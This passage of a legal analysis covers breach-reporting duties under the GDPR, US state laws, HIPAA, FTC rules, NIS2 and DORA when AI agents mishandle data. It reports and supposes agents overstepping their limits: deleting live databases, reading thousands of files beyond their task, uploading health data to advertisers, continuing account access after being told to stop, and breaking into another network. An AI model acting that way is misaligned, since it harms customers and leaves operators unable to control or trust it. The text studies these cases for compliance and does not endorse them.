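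Doubt counts in favour of notifying the regulator, since the exemption applies only if risk is unlikely. If an operator can tell from its logs that an agent opened a customer file, but not whether the agent copied it elsewhere, the operator cannot easily conclude that risk is unlikely.

The 72-hour period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, and the EDPB allows a short investigation first to establish whether there was one. Agents make it harder to determine when the controller became aware. A coding agent may record in its log that it has deleted the customer table, and no person may read the entry for days. Since the agent is a tool and not a member of staff, the unread entry probably does not make the controller aware. But the EDPB expects controllers to have measures for detecting breaches promptly, and a company that lets an agent edit live data and never checks the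 agent's logs would struggle to show that it had any.

Article 33 lets the controller supply information in phases, so the first notification can be brief. A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must give reasons for the delay. The controller does not have to contact the people affected by a high-risk breach if encryption made the data unintelligible, or if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it may make a public announcement instead.

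Many operators run agents on their business customers' data. Under the GDPR, such an operator is a processor, meaning that it handles personal data on behalf of a controller. A processor must tell the controller about any breach without undue delay, however small the risk. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for this, but contracts often do. The EDPB considers the controller aware of the breach once the processor has informed it, so a slow processor also delays the controller's own notifications.

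It may be hard to identify the controller. Bristows, a law firm, asks whether it is the developer who designed the agent's functions and safeguards or the business that set it the task, and suggests that regulators may settle on joint control. The Spanish authority, however, looks to whoever deploys the agent. Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself what to do with a client's data becomes the controller for that use. It is an open question whether a processor has decided anything when its agent reuses the data unprompted, and the answer determines whether the processor has to report to the client or directly to the regulator.

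### An example: 40,000 records and 30 hours

A Dutch furniture retailer asks a coding agent to remove test accounts from its customer database. At 09:00 on Monday, the agent deletes all 40,000 customer records, which hold names, addresses, phone numbers and past orders. An engineer notices the empty table at 09:20. The retailer restores the records from a backup at 15:00 on Tuesday.

This is a personal data breach, even though the agent had a valid login. The agent accidentally destroyed personal data, and the safeguards that should have prevented this did not work. The data were successfully restored, which affects the risk, but the incident is still a breach because the retailer lost access to the data for 30 hours.

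The retailer should then check the agent's logs for any sign that the agent copied the records before deleting them, because that would add a breach of confidentiality. It should also check how old the backup is. If the retailer made the backup at midnight, nine hours of new orders and changes of address are missing, and some customers' records are now wrong.

Suppose that the logs are clean, staff can rebuild the missing orders from confirmation emails, and some sofas arrive a day late. The delay is hardly a risk to anyone's rights and freedoms, so the retailer can record the breach in its register without notifying anyone. If it concludes that there is such a risk, it has until 09:20 on Thursday to notify the regulator. Had the deletion happened on a Friday, the 72 hours would have run through the weekend.

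The same 30 hours can lead to the opposite answer in another business. In one example in the EDPB's guidelines, a hospital cannot reach its medical records for 30 hours after a cyberattack, and the EDPB concludes that the hospital must notify both the regulator and the patients. The patients would be no better off if an agent had deleted the records. A payroll company probably falls in between. If 40,000 people receive their wages two days late and a few of them miss a rent payment, the financial harm is serious enough to report to the regulator but perhaps not to count as a high risk.

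If the furniture retailer rents its database from a software supplier and the supplier's agent made the mistake, the supplier is a processor and must alert the retailer. PocketOS had much the same role for the car rental firms that used its software. A supplier with 200 business clients may have to send 200 alerts. The clients may reach different conclusions about the risk, because a lost booking matters more at a dialysis clinic than at a florist's.

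### Italy and the ChatGPT bug

A software fault at OpenAI led to a test of these rules before agents were common. On 20 March 2023, a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored data let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the queue and go to the next person. Other users might also have seen the name, email address, payment address and last four card digits of about 1.2 percent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the bug and published an explanation within days.

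OpenAI did not notify the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, of the breach. At the end of March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until late April. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach, had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent enough with users and had no proper age checks. The missed notification probably accounted for only a small part of the fine.

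OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision in March 2026, so the case is weak authority on the penalty for a missed notification. It is more useful as an example of how a regulator reasons. An ordinary programming error caused the software to send data to the wrong people. There was no intruder, and the users had valid accounts. The Garante still treated this as a breach that OpenAI should have reported, and did not accept a public blog post as a substitute for a notification.

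OpenAI also had no establishment in the EU at the time. A company with a main establishment in one member state can generally deal with that country's regulator as the lead authority for the whole EU. A company without one has to notify the authority in each country where the breach affects people. Small companies outside Europe that run agents on European customers' data may not expect this.

### The Digital Omnibus

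In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the notification rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would extend the deadline for notifying the regulator from 72 to 96 hours and raise the threshold for notification. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an official summary of the proposal, also describes a common reporting template and a single portal for reports under several laws.

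The extra day is the less important of these changes. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects it to "make very little difference for most companies", because they will still send vague first reports and add the detail later. An operator reconstructing what an agent did over several hundred steps might value the extra time somewhat more, but it would seldom finish within it.

The proposed change to the notification threshold matters more. At present a controller must notify unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk, whereas under the proposal it would have to notify only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). This would raise the level of risk that triggers notification, and uncertainty would count against notifying instead of for it. An operator that cannot tell whether its agent copied a file has to report today, but under the new wording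 it could often argue that it had no positive reason to expect serious harm.

The new threshold for reporting a breach to the regulator is the one that already applies to telling the people affected. Organisations would no longer have to report breaches that they must currently report only to the regulator. The table gives the likely result for several agent incidents, assuming the organisation is a controller under the GDPR. Some results are close calls, and small changes in the facts could alter them.

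| What the agent does | Duty today | Duty under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a furniture retailer's customer records, restored after 30 hours | Register only | Register only |
| Deletes payroll records, so that wages arrive two days late | Regulator | Register only |
| Deletes a hospital's medical records, restored after 30 hours | Regulator and patients | Regulator and patients |
| Sends a few hundred customers' names and order histories to the wrong business partner | Regulator | Register only |
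| Reads customer files beyond its task, with no sign that data left the company | Register at most | Register at most |
| Publishes customers' health notes on an open website | Regulator and customers | Regulator and customers |

The incidents that would no longer be reported have moderate consequences, but their causes may be just as serious as those of the incidents that would still be reported. The same faulty permission could let a company's agent delete payroll records and a hospital's agent delete medical records, but only the hospital would have to notify the regulator.

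According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. They opposed a separate proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. That change could have removed more agent incidents from the GDPR altogether, because a company might have argued that the coded records its agent leaked were not personal data.

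In May, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, produced a compromise text that kept the high-risk threshold, the internal register and the duty to assess the risk of each breach individually. Under this text, the EDPB would publish a list of circumstances in which a high risk is likely and another of circumstances in which it is not, and would review the high-risk list at least every three years. Those lists could settle some of the uncertainty about agents, for example by stating how controllers should treat a breach when they cannot reconstruct what the agent did.

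The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position includes the 96-hour deadline and changes the rules on which breaches organisations must notify. The member states rejected the narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

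They also rejected the Commission's single portal, which would have passed one report from an organisation to every authority entitled to it under the GDPR, NIS2 and the EU's rules for the financial sector. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would have had to test the portal before it opened. The Council prefers one entry point in each member state, with an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Either design would save an operator some paperwork when its agent both exposes personal data and brings down a service. The operator would still have to work out which laws the incident falls under, because each law would keep its own conditions for reporting.

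None of this is law yet. Two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), but Parliament has not adopted a position, and the final negotiations cannot begin until it does. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped in late November for a position in the first quarter of 2027, while a parliamentary adviser expected the talks to run past February. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the European People's Party. Until the institutions agree, controllers still have 72 hours to report a breach, and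 the lower threshold for reporting still applies.

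## Were personal data affected? The American rules

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR's breach rules. Merken and Scarcella note that no comprehensive federal law requires companies to report data breaches, though some federal statutes do for particular industries. An operator whose agent has mishandled personal data must check the law of each state where the affected people live, as well as the federal rules for health care and finance. The District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands also have breach laws, according to *Data Breaches*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General.

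### The common pattern in state law

Most states followed the model California set in 2002, now section 1798.82 of its Civil Code. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the version in force since 1 January 2026. A breach occurs when somebody acquires computerised data without authorisation and so compromises the confidentiality, integrity or security of personal information. A business must notify Californians if it reasonably believes that an "unauthorized person" has acquired their unencrypted data, or their encrypted data together with the key.

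American breach laws define personal information much more narrowly than the GDPR does. They usually require a name combined with a listed item, such as a social security or passport number, a card number with its security code, medical or health insurance information, or genetic data. A username or email address also counts together with its password.

The 2026 version of California's law requires businesses to notify people within 30 days of discovering a breach, where the old version only required them to avoid unreasonable delay. A business may take longer if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach, and operators reconstructing what an agent did will probably rely on this exception often. If a business must notify more than 500 Californians, it must also send the state Attorney General a sample copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them.

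Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group that supported the amendment, found in its survey *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) that only about 10 percent of Californian notices with known dates from 2020 to 2025 would have met the 30-day limit. The survey covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Of these 51 jurisdictions, 20 set a deadline in days and 36 require a report to the attorney general or another state agency.

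### Deletion, and data outside the list

Under the Californian model, deleting data is not a breach. When PocketOS's agent wiped the company's database, no outsider is known to have obtained the renters' records, so the deletion alone would not have required a notice to any Californian renters. The definition covers harm to the data's "integrity", but only when someone has acquired the data. Under the GDPR, the same deletion is a breach, and the controller has to assess its consequences.

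Many disclosures also fall outside the model. If an agent sends a few hundred customers' names and order histories to the wrong business partner, a European controller must usually tell its regulator. A Californian business does not have to tell anyone, because order histories are not on the list. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only 24 jurisdictions explicitly cover medical information and only 22 cover biometric data. Some states excuse a company from giving notice if harm is unlikely, but California's section has no such exception.

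### States where access is enough

In some states, unauthorised access is a breach even if nobody takes a copy. Florida's definition refers only to access. New York's covers either access or acquisition, and a company deciding whether there was access may consider signs that someone without valid authorisation viewed, used or altered the data. Connecticut's also covers either, and its attorney general, William Tong, reminded businesses in a 2026 memo that the duty to disclose breaches applies when they use AI, according to Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026).

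These laws apply more easily to agents, because showing that an agent opened a file is often easier than showing that anybody acquired it. They still don't cover an agent that deletes a table without reading it, unless the deletion counts as unauthorised access.

According to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Attorney General Releases 2025 CTDPA Enforcement Report*, Tong's office starts counting Connecticut's 60-day notice period on the day a company becomes aware of suspicious activity, even if the company has yet to work out the full effect on personal information. The office received 1,830 breach notices in 2025 and sent 63 warning letters about alleged delays. An operator in Connecticut could therefore use up much of the 60 days while its engineers are still treating an agent's odd behaviour as a technical fault.

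### Does "employee or agent" include software?

Many state laws share California's exception for good-faith acquisition of personal data by "an employee or agent" of the business. Under this exception, a company doesn't have to notify customers every time an employee opens the wrong file by mistake. California's version applies only if the information "is not used or subject to further unauthorized disclosure", which, read literally, would rule out even proper uses. Alabama's version, as summarised in Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Law Chart* (2025), is clearer because it rules out only uses unrelated to the business and further unauthorised uses.

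California's section does not define "agent". The most natural reading comes from agency law, in which an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that the relationship requires the agent's consent and carries duties of loyalty and care. They describe AI agents as "fundamentally software", and software cannot consent or owe duties. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

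Federal rules on similar subjects use "agent" in this sense. The breach rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, uses "the federal common law of agency" to determine who is an agent (*Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, eCFR, 2009). The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule for financial firms (eCFR, 2002) refers to any "employee, contractor, agent, customer, or other person", which implies that agents are persons. Neither rule controls the meaning of a California statute, but the state's legislators probably used the word in the same sense in 2002.

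The case for including software in the exception rests on the exception's purpose. Companies now give AI agents work that clerks used to do, and it would be odd if a harmless mistake required thousands of notification letters only when software made it. Courts might also extend agency law by analogy. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects agency law to be one of the most important frameworks for AI agents, though it doubts that courts will treat them as legal persons. "Good faith" would still be hard to apply to software because it describes a state of mind, but a court could consider the operator's good faith.

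The narrower reading is probably correct, but it is less harsh on operators than it first appears. If software is only an instrument, the employee who set it the task, or the business itself, acquired the data. An employee acting in good faith can rely on the exception without anyone having to decide what the software is. The furniture retailer whose agent read 3,000 customer files to answer one complaint would probably owe no notice in California on either reading, because no unauthorised person has the files.

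The reading matters more in states where unauthorised access alone counts as a breach. If the retailer were in Florida and had told the AI agent to open only the complainant's file, the agent's access to the other files would arguably be unauthorised. Florida's exception for good-faith access also refers to an "employee or agent", so the retailer would have to argue that either the AI agent or the employee behind it qualifies.

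The exception no longer applies once an outsider receives the data without permission. This can happen unnoticed if an employee uses an agent the company never approved, because the agent may send customer files to a developer with which the company has no contract. The law firm Alston & Bird's advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) recommends keeping an inventory of agents that includes this "shadow AI".

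No American court or attorney general appears to have decided whether "employee or agent" includes software. The closest case, Amazon v. Perplexity, concerns computer-access law. Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts using passwords the customers had given it, and allegedly continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. The court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and issued an injunction, which was on hold pending an appeal when Alston & Bird described the case in July. The decision suggests that a valid password does not by itself make an agent's access authorised. But Amazon was objecting to another company's agent, whereas the exception concerns a company's own agents.

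California has also barred defendants from escaping civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. That law does not settle whether an agent's access to its operator's files is a breach.

State attorneys general have so far relied on other laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. They said the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and told it to preserve its records and stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the intrusion. They did not accuse it of failing to send breach notices. Later that month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws.

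### Why HIPAA catches more

HIPAA applies to most health care providers, to health insurers, and to the companies that handle patient data for them, which it calls business associates. Its definition of a breach covers any "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of protected health information that the HIPAA privacy rules do not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. The eCFR text of 4 June 2026 still contains the definition adopted in 2013.

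Even an appointment time is protected if a hospital's records link it to a patient, because protection isn't limited to a short list of sensitive items. Whether the agent had a valid login also matters less than whether the privacy rules allowed what it did. Those rules generally require a hospital to use no more patient information than a task needs. If a billing agent reads 3,000 charts to answer a question about one invoice, the hospital has probably broken the rules by using the charts it didn't need, even if the agent's login was valid and no data left the hospital's systems.

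The hospital must then presume that a breach has occurred unless it can demonstrate a low probability that the information has been compromised. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

- what information was involved and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk since

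The hospital bears the burden of proof, so the agent's logs matter. A complete log showing that the data in the 3,000 charts stayed on the hospital's own systems would probably be enough to avoid notification. A hospital that cannot tell what its agent did with the charts has little evidence to put in the assessment.

Three exceptions apply before any risk assessment. The first covers unintentional access or use by a workforce member, or a "person acting under the authority" of the organisation, if the person acted in good faith and within the scope of that authority. The second covers inadvertent disclosures between authorised people at the same organisation. The third applies if the hospital believes in good faith that an unauthorised recipient could not have kept the information.

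The first exception raises the same question about software as the state laws do, and adds a condition about the scope of authority. Desai and Riedl illustrate how agency law handles scope with an assistant who is told to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant may choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, because a reasonable person could believe that the instruction allowed it. It is much harder to believe that a question about one invoice allows somebody to read 3,000 charts, so the exception might not cover the billing agent even if a court treated it as a person.

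A hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The 60 days can start on the day the hospital would have discovered the breach with reasonable diligence, so leaving an agent's logs unread may not delay the deadline. If the breach affects at least 500 people, the hospital must notify the federal health department at the same time as the patients. It must also notify prominent media outlets if more than 500 of those people live in one state. Breaches affecting fewer than 500 people must be reported to the department yearly.

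### Health apps and the GoodRx case

Many health apps are outside HIPAA. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* covers vendors of personal health records and certain related companies. These records are electronic and can draw a person's health information from several sources. The rule defines a breach as the acquisition of unsecured health information without the individual's authorisation. A company therefore cannot rule out a breach by showing that its agent had permission to use the database, because the user must have authorised the acquisition.

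The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on prescription drugs. According to the FTC, GoodRx had shared information about users' medicines and health conditions with Facebook, Google and other companies for advertising, without the users' authorisation. Tracking software that GoodRx itself had installed sent the data, with no intruder involved. The FTC treated the sharing as a breach that GoodRx should have reported, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

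Amendments in 2024 wrote that interpretation into the rule, which now expressly covers unauthorised disclosures. The law firm Wyrick Robbins, in *Don't Call It a Breach Rule*, reads the amended rule as also covering a company's own uses of health information that go beyond what the user authorised. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduced in February 2026, unauthorised access is presumed to be acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence otherwise.

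GoodRx is the best American precedent for an agent that leaks data by going too far in carrying out its task. Suppose the company behind a diabetes app asks a marketing agent to find more customers, and the agent uploads current users' names and blood sugar readings to an advertising platform to look for similar people. The company may not have intended this, but the users did not authorise it, and the GoodRx case did not depend on an intruder or a broken password.

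### Financial firms

The Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers, debt collectors and tax preparation firms. Since May 2024 they have had to report a "notification event" to the FTC if it involves at least 500 consumers. Honigman's *FTC Adds Data Breach Reporting Requirement to Its GLB Safeguards Rule* quotes the definition, which refers to acquisition "without the authorization of the individual to which the information pertains". As with health apps, the test is whether the customer gave permission. The rule also presumes that access to the data is acquisition.

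The firm has 30 days from discovery to report. Under the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), the report must give the types of information involved, the number of consumers affected and a general description of the event. The rule does not require the firm to tell its customers; state law covers that. According to Alston & Bird, one of the FTC's main reasons for the rule was to monitor new threats to data security. That purpose is closer to learning from incidents than the purpose of most breach laws.

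Under the SEC's Regulation S-P, brokers, investment funds and registered investment advisers have a duty to their customers that is separate from what a listed company must tell investors. The SEC amended the regulation in 2024, with compliance dates of 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones. A firm must notify customers within 30 days of becoming aware that someone has accessed or used their sensitive information without authorisation, or is reasonably likely to have done so. It need not notify them if a reasonable investigation shows that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely.

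Regulation S-P treats information as sensitive if its compromise could create a reasonably likely risk of substantial harm or inconvenience, instead of using a fixed list. It also requires firms to ensure that their service providers report breaches to them within 72 hours, which will matter to brokers that rent their AI agents from a software company.

Under older guidance from their federal regulators, banks must tell the regulator about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, and tell customers if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse complains that the regulators do not publish these reports. It also found that 42 jurisdictions exempt financial institutions that comply with the main federal financial privacy law, and that 33 exempt organisations covered by HIPAA. For these organisations, federal rules therefore replace state law in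 much of the country.

### An example: 620 appointments

A hospital in Sacramento uses an agent to schedule appointments. On Monday 2 March 2026 the agent emails a list of 620 patients to the wrong clinic, an independent practice with a similar name. The list gives each patient's name, appointment time, department and doctor. All the patients live in California. A receptionist at the clinic reports the mistake the same afternoon.

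The table shows the likely result under each rule. The last three rules do not apply to the hospital, so their rows show the likely result if a different business made the same mistake with its own customers' appointments.

| Rule | Who made the mistake | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | The hospital | Notify patients, the health department and the media by 1 May, unless the risk assessment shows a low probability of compromise |
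| California Civil Code | The hospital | Notify patients by 1 April and send a sample to the Attorney General, if the list contains medical information |
| FTC health rule | An app that keeps personal health records | Notify users, the FTC and the media within 60 days |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | A tax preparation firm | Notify the FTC within 30 days |
| Regulation S-P | A stockbroker | Probably nothing |

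Under HIPAA, the email is an impermissible disclosure. The exception for unintentional access does not cover disclosures, and the exception for disclosures within an organisation does not apply because the clinic belongs to a different one. The receptionist has opened the email, so the hospital cannot claim that the recipient was unable to keep the information, and it must rely on the risk assessment. An oncology appointment reveals a good deal about a patient, but Accountable's *HIPAA Breach Definition* notes that the risk is typically lower when the recipient must also comply with HIPAA, as the clinic must. If the clinic confirms in writing that it has deleted the list and sent it to nobody, the hospital has a reasonable case for not notifying anyone. The hospital should also ask whether the clinic uses an agent to process incoming mail, since that agent may have copied the names into its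 own records.

California's law could still require the hospital to write to patients, because the clinic is an unauthorised person and has acquired the list. The department names probably make the list medical information, although names and times alone might not qualify. A hospital that follows HIPAA's rules on the content of notices is deemed to have met California's content rules, but the law expressly keeps its other duties in place. The hospital might argue that prompt deletion meant the list was never compromised, but the statute doesn't provide for a risk assessment that would support this. A separate Californian statute gives licensed hospitals a shorter deadline, 15 business days, to tell patients and the state health department about unauthorised disclosures.

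Had the hospital and its patients been in a state that leaves medical information off its list, only HIPAA would have mattered.

The results differ for the other businesses because their rules protect different things. The health app cannot rely on a low probability of compromise to avoid reporting, because the FTC's health rule has no such test. The tax firm must report because even the fact that somebody is a client can be protected customer information. The stockbroker probably has nothing to report, because few people would suffer substantial harm if a stranger learned when they were meeting their broker.

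If the hospital's agent had deleted the 620 appointments instead of emailing them, the patients could have been much worse off, since some might have missed chemotherapy. But nobody would have acquired or disclosed anything, so California's breach law would not apply and HIPAA's breach rule probably would not either. HIPAA's separate security rule counts unauthorised destruction of data as a security incident. If a software supplier ran the agent, its contract with the hospital would have to require it to report the incident, but the hospital would not have to pass the report on to the patients or the government.

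## Was a network or service compromised?

If a hospital's agent deletes 620 appointments, American breach laws probably do not require a report, because nobody has acquired any data. In the EU, the hospital would also have to consider NIS2, which requires organisations in important sectors to report serious service failures even if no personal data are involved. Banks, insurers and software manufacturers in the EU have similar duties. In the US, banks must report major outages, and a much broader rule for critical infrastructure is awaiting White House approval.

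Laws on compromised networks and services cover harms caused by an organisation's own AI agents better than most breach laws do, because most of their triggers depend on what happened to the service rather than who caused it. Coverage is harder to determine where these laws use a few terms written with intruders in mind, such as "malicious" and "without lawful authority".

### Who must report under NIS2

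NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), covers organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport, health care, water, food and digital infrastructure, if they are at least medium-sized. That generally means at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. It also covers some organisations of any size, such as telecoms companies, central government bodies and the only provider of an essential service in a country. Public bodies that work in law enforcement are exempt, so a European police force would have no duty under NIS2 if an agent flooded its tip line with false reports.

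A directive binds companies through national laws, and many countries were slow to pass them. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* counted 23 member states that, as of November 2024, had missed the October deadline. Operators therefore have to check the national law as well as the directive.

Article 23 of NIS2 requires an organisation to report any incident that has a significant impact on its own services. If an operator's agent breaks into someone else's network while the operator's services run normally, the operator does not have to report the break-in under the directive.

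### What counts as a significant incident

Article 6 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services offered through network and information systems. (Data are authentic if they come from the source they appear to come from.) The definition does not mention an attacker, permission or intention, so an agent that shuts down a hospital's booking system with a valid login has caused an incident.

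An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or companies. The incident must have happened, but the damage need only be possible. If an agent corrupts a power company's control data and an engineer restores them before any home loses electricity, the company may still have to report, because the corruption could have caused a blackout. If a safeguard had stopped the agent before it changed anything, the event would have been a near miss, which the company may report voluntarily.

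The organisation reports to its national cybersecurity authority or response team in three stages:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident
- a notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of its severity and impact
- a final report within one month of that notification

The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which suggests that other incidents are reportable too. Unlike a GDPR notification, the final report must describe the likely root cause or type of threat. That could mean explaining why a coding agent had a key that could delete live data.

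### The numbers for digital services

Hospitals and power companies have to apply the general wording of Article 23, along with any national guidance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) gives more precise criteria for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and a few other digital businesses. The table shows the criteria for cloud providers.

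| What happens | When it is significant | Must the company suspect malice? |
|---|---|---|
| The service is completely unavailable | After more than 30 minutes | No |
| The service is slow or lacks some functions | After more than an hour, if it affects over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | No |
| An event compromises data | If it affects over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | No |
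| An event compromises data, however few users it affects | If a suspectedly malicious action caused it | Yes |
| Somebody gains unauthorised access | If the access could cause severe operational disruption | Yes |
| The company loses money | If direct losses exceed, or could exceed, €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | No |
| The company's trade secrets leak | If the incident has caused or could cause the leak | No |
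| Somebody dies or suffers considerable damage to their health | If the incident has caused or could cause it | No |

PocketOS's outage lasted 30 hours, far beyond the 30-minute limit for a complete outage. A European company would have to report such an outage if its booking software counted as a cloud service, as software rented over the internet generally does. This would be true whether or not the database held personal data or the agent had permission to use the token. The exception for scheduled maintenance, which resembles the GDPR's, would not apply because nobody had planned to delete the live database.

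The cause matters most when an agent compromises a small amount of data. Suppose a cloud provider has 2 million users in the EU, and its own agent copies the private files of 300 of them into a public folder. The 5 percent threshold would be 100,000 users, so this incident would fall well below it. If a hacker had copied the files, the provider would have had to report even if only one user was affected. The GDPR might still require a report if the files held personal data, but not if they held engineering drawings.

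The gap is wider for data centres, whose criteria cover data compromised by a suspected malicious action but have no alternative based on the number of users. If a data centre's agent corrupts every customer's data without interrupting the service, the company must report it only if it meets one of the general criteria, such as financial loss. Companies that run the internet's address system must report any compromise of certain important data, whatever the cause, although some of these companies have an exception for small misconfigurations.

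Because of the word "suspectedly", it matters what the company knows at the time. A company that doesn't know whose agents broke in, as was the case for Hugging Face at first, would suspect malice. A company that recognises its own agent in the logs probably wouldn't, so it might have to report an intrusion by someone else's agent but not the same behaviour by its own.

Two incidents count as one significant incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the threshold for financial loss. For a company with a turnover of €8 million, the threshold is €400,000. If the company's agent deleted a database twice in that period through the same faulty permission, at a cost of €250,000 each time, the combined loss would exceed the threshold. The company must count overtime, lost revenue, compensation and legal advice, but not fines or later improvements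 to its systems.

As under the GDPR, the reporting period starts when the company is reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred. According to the European Commission, the company must also promptly assess any potential incident that a customer, journalist or other outsider brings to its attention.

### Banks and insurers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies, investment firms and other financial businesses in the EU since January 2025, and replaces NIS2's reporting rules for them. Article 3(8) defines an "ICT-related incident" (ICT is information and communication technology) as an event, or a series of linked events, that the firm did not plan, that compromises the security of its network and information systems, and that harms data or the firm's services. An event that the firm did not plan meets the first of these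 conditions even if an agent planned every step.

Firms must report only major incidents, as defined in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). A major incident must have affected critical services, such as systems that support an important function or financial services that require a licence. It must also either meet at least two of six thresholds or involve successful, malicious and unauthorised access that could lead to data losses.

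A firm must send its first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The standard forms are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025).

### An example: 9,000 duplicate payments

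An Austrian bank uses an agent to send customers' payments. At 10:00 on Tuesday, another bank's system responds slowly. The agent wrongly classifies a batch of 9,000 payments as failed and resends it. Its repeated requests overload the payment service, which is down from 10:10 until 13:10. The bank spends €180,000 on compensation, overtime and covering duplicate payments. The agent has permission to send payments and retry failed ones, and no outsider is involved.

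Payment services require a licence, so the incident affected a critical service. The next table applies the six thresholds.

| Criterion | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | For example, over 100,000 customers, or over 10% of average daily transactions | Depends on the bank's size |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different customers | Probably met |
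| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours' downtime in systems that support important functions | Met |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states | Depends on where the customers are |
| Data losses | An effect on data that harms the bank's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | Arguable |
| Cost | Over €100,000 | Met |

The downtime and the cost are enough to make the incident major.

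The affected transactions include both the duplicates and the payments that customers could not make. If the bank handles 200,000 payments on an average day, the 9,000 duplicates amount to 4.5 percent. If payments arrive evenly through the day, the three-hour outage held up about 25,000 more, which brings the total to about 34,000, or 17 percent.

The counting rules also make reporting more likely in other ways. Downtime runs until the bank has provided any delayed services, so if clearing the backlog took until 16:00, the bank must count nearly six hours. It cannot subtract from its costs any money it later recovers from the people it paid twice. If the service had been down for only 90 minutes with no backlog, the bank would have needed to meet another threshold besides cost.

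Suppose staff notice the problem at 10:15 and classify it as major at 14:00. The first notification is due by 18:00. If the bank sends it at 18:00, the intermediate report is due by the same time on Friday.

### Was the bank's system "compromised"?

The bank might argue that nothing compromised its security. The agent used its authorised access for the intended purpose and made a mistake. In ordinary speech, a compromised system is one that somebody has broken into.

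This argument is weak for the outage. DORA uses NIS2's definition of security, the ability of systems to resist "any event" that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A flood of repeated requests from an agent is such an event, and the payment service did not withstand it. The European Commission takes the same approach to preventing incidents under NIS2, where companies must protect their systems against technical failures and human error as well as malicious acts.

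The duplicate payments are harder to classify on their own. Under DORA's classification rules, an incident affects the integrity of data if an unauthorised change makes the data inaccurate or incomplete. If the service had kept running, the bank's records would have been accurate, as they were for the agent that booked forty hotel rooms. This would be true even if the second payment counted as unauthorised because the agent had authority to pay each bill only once.

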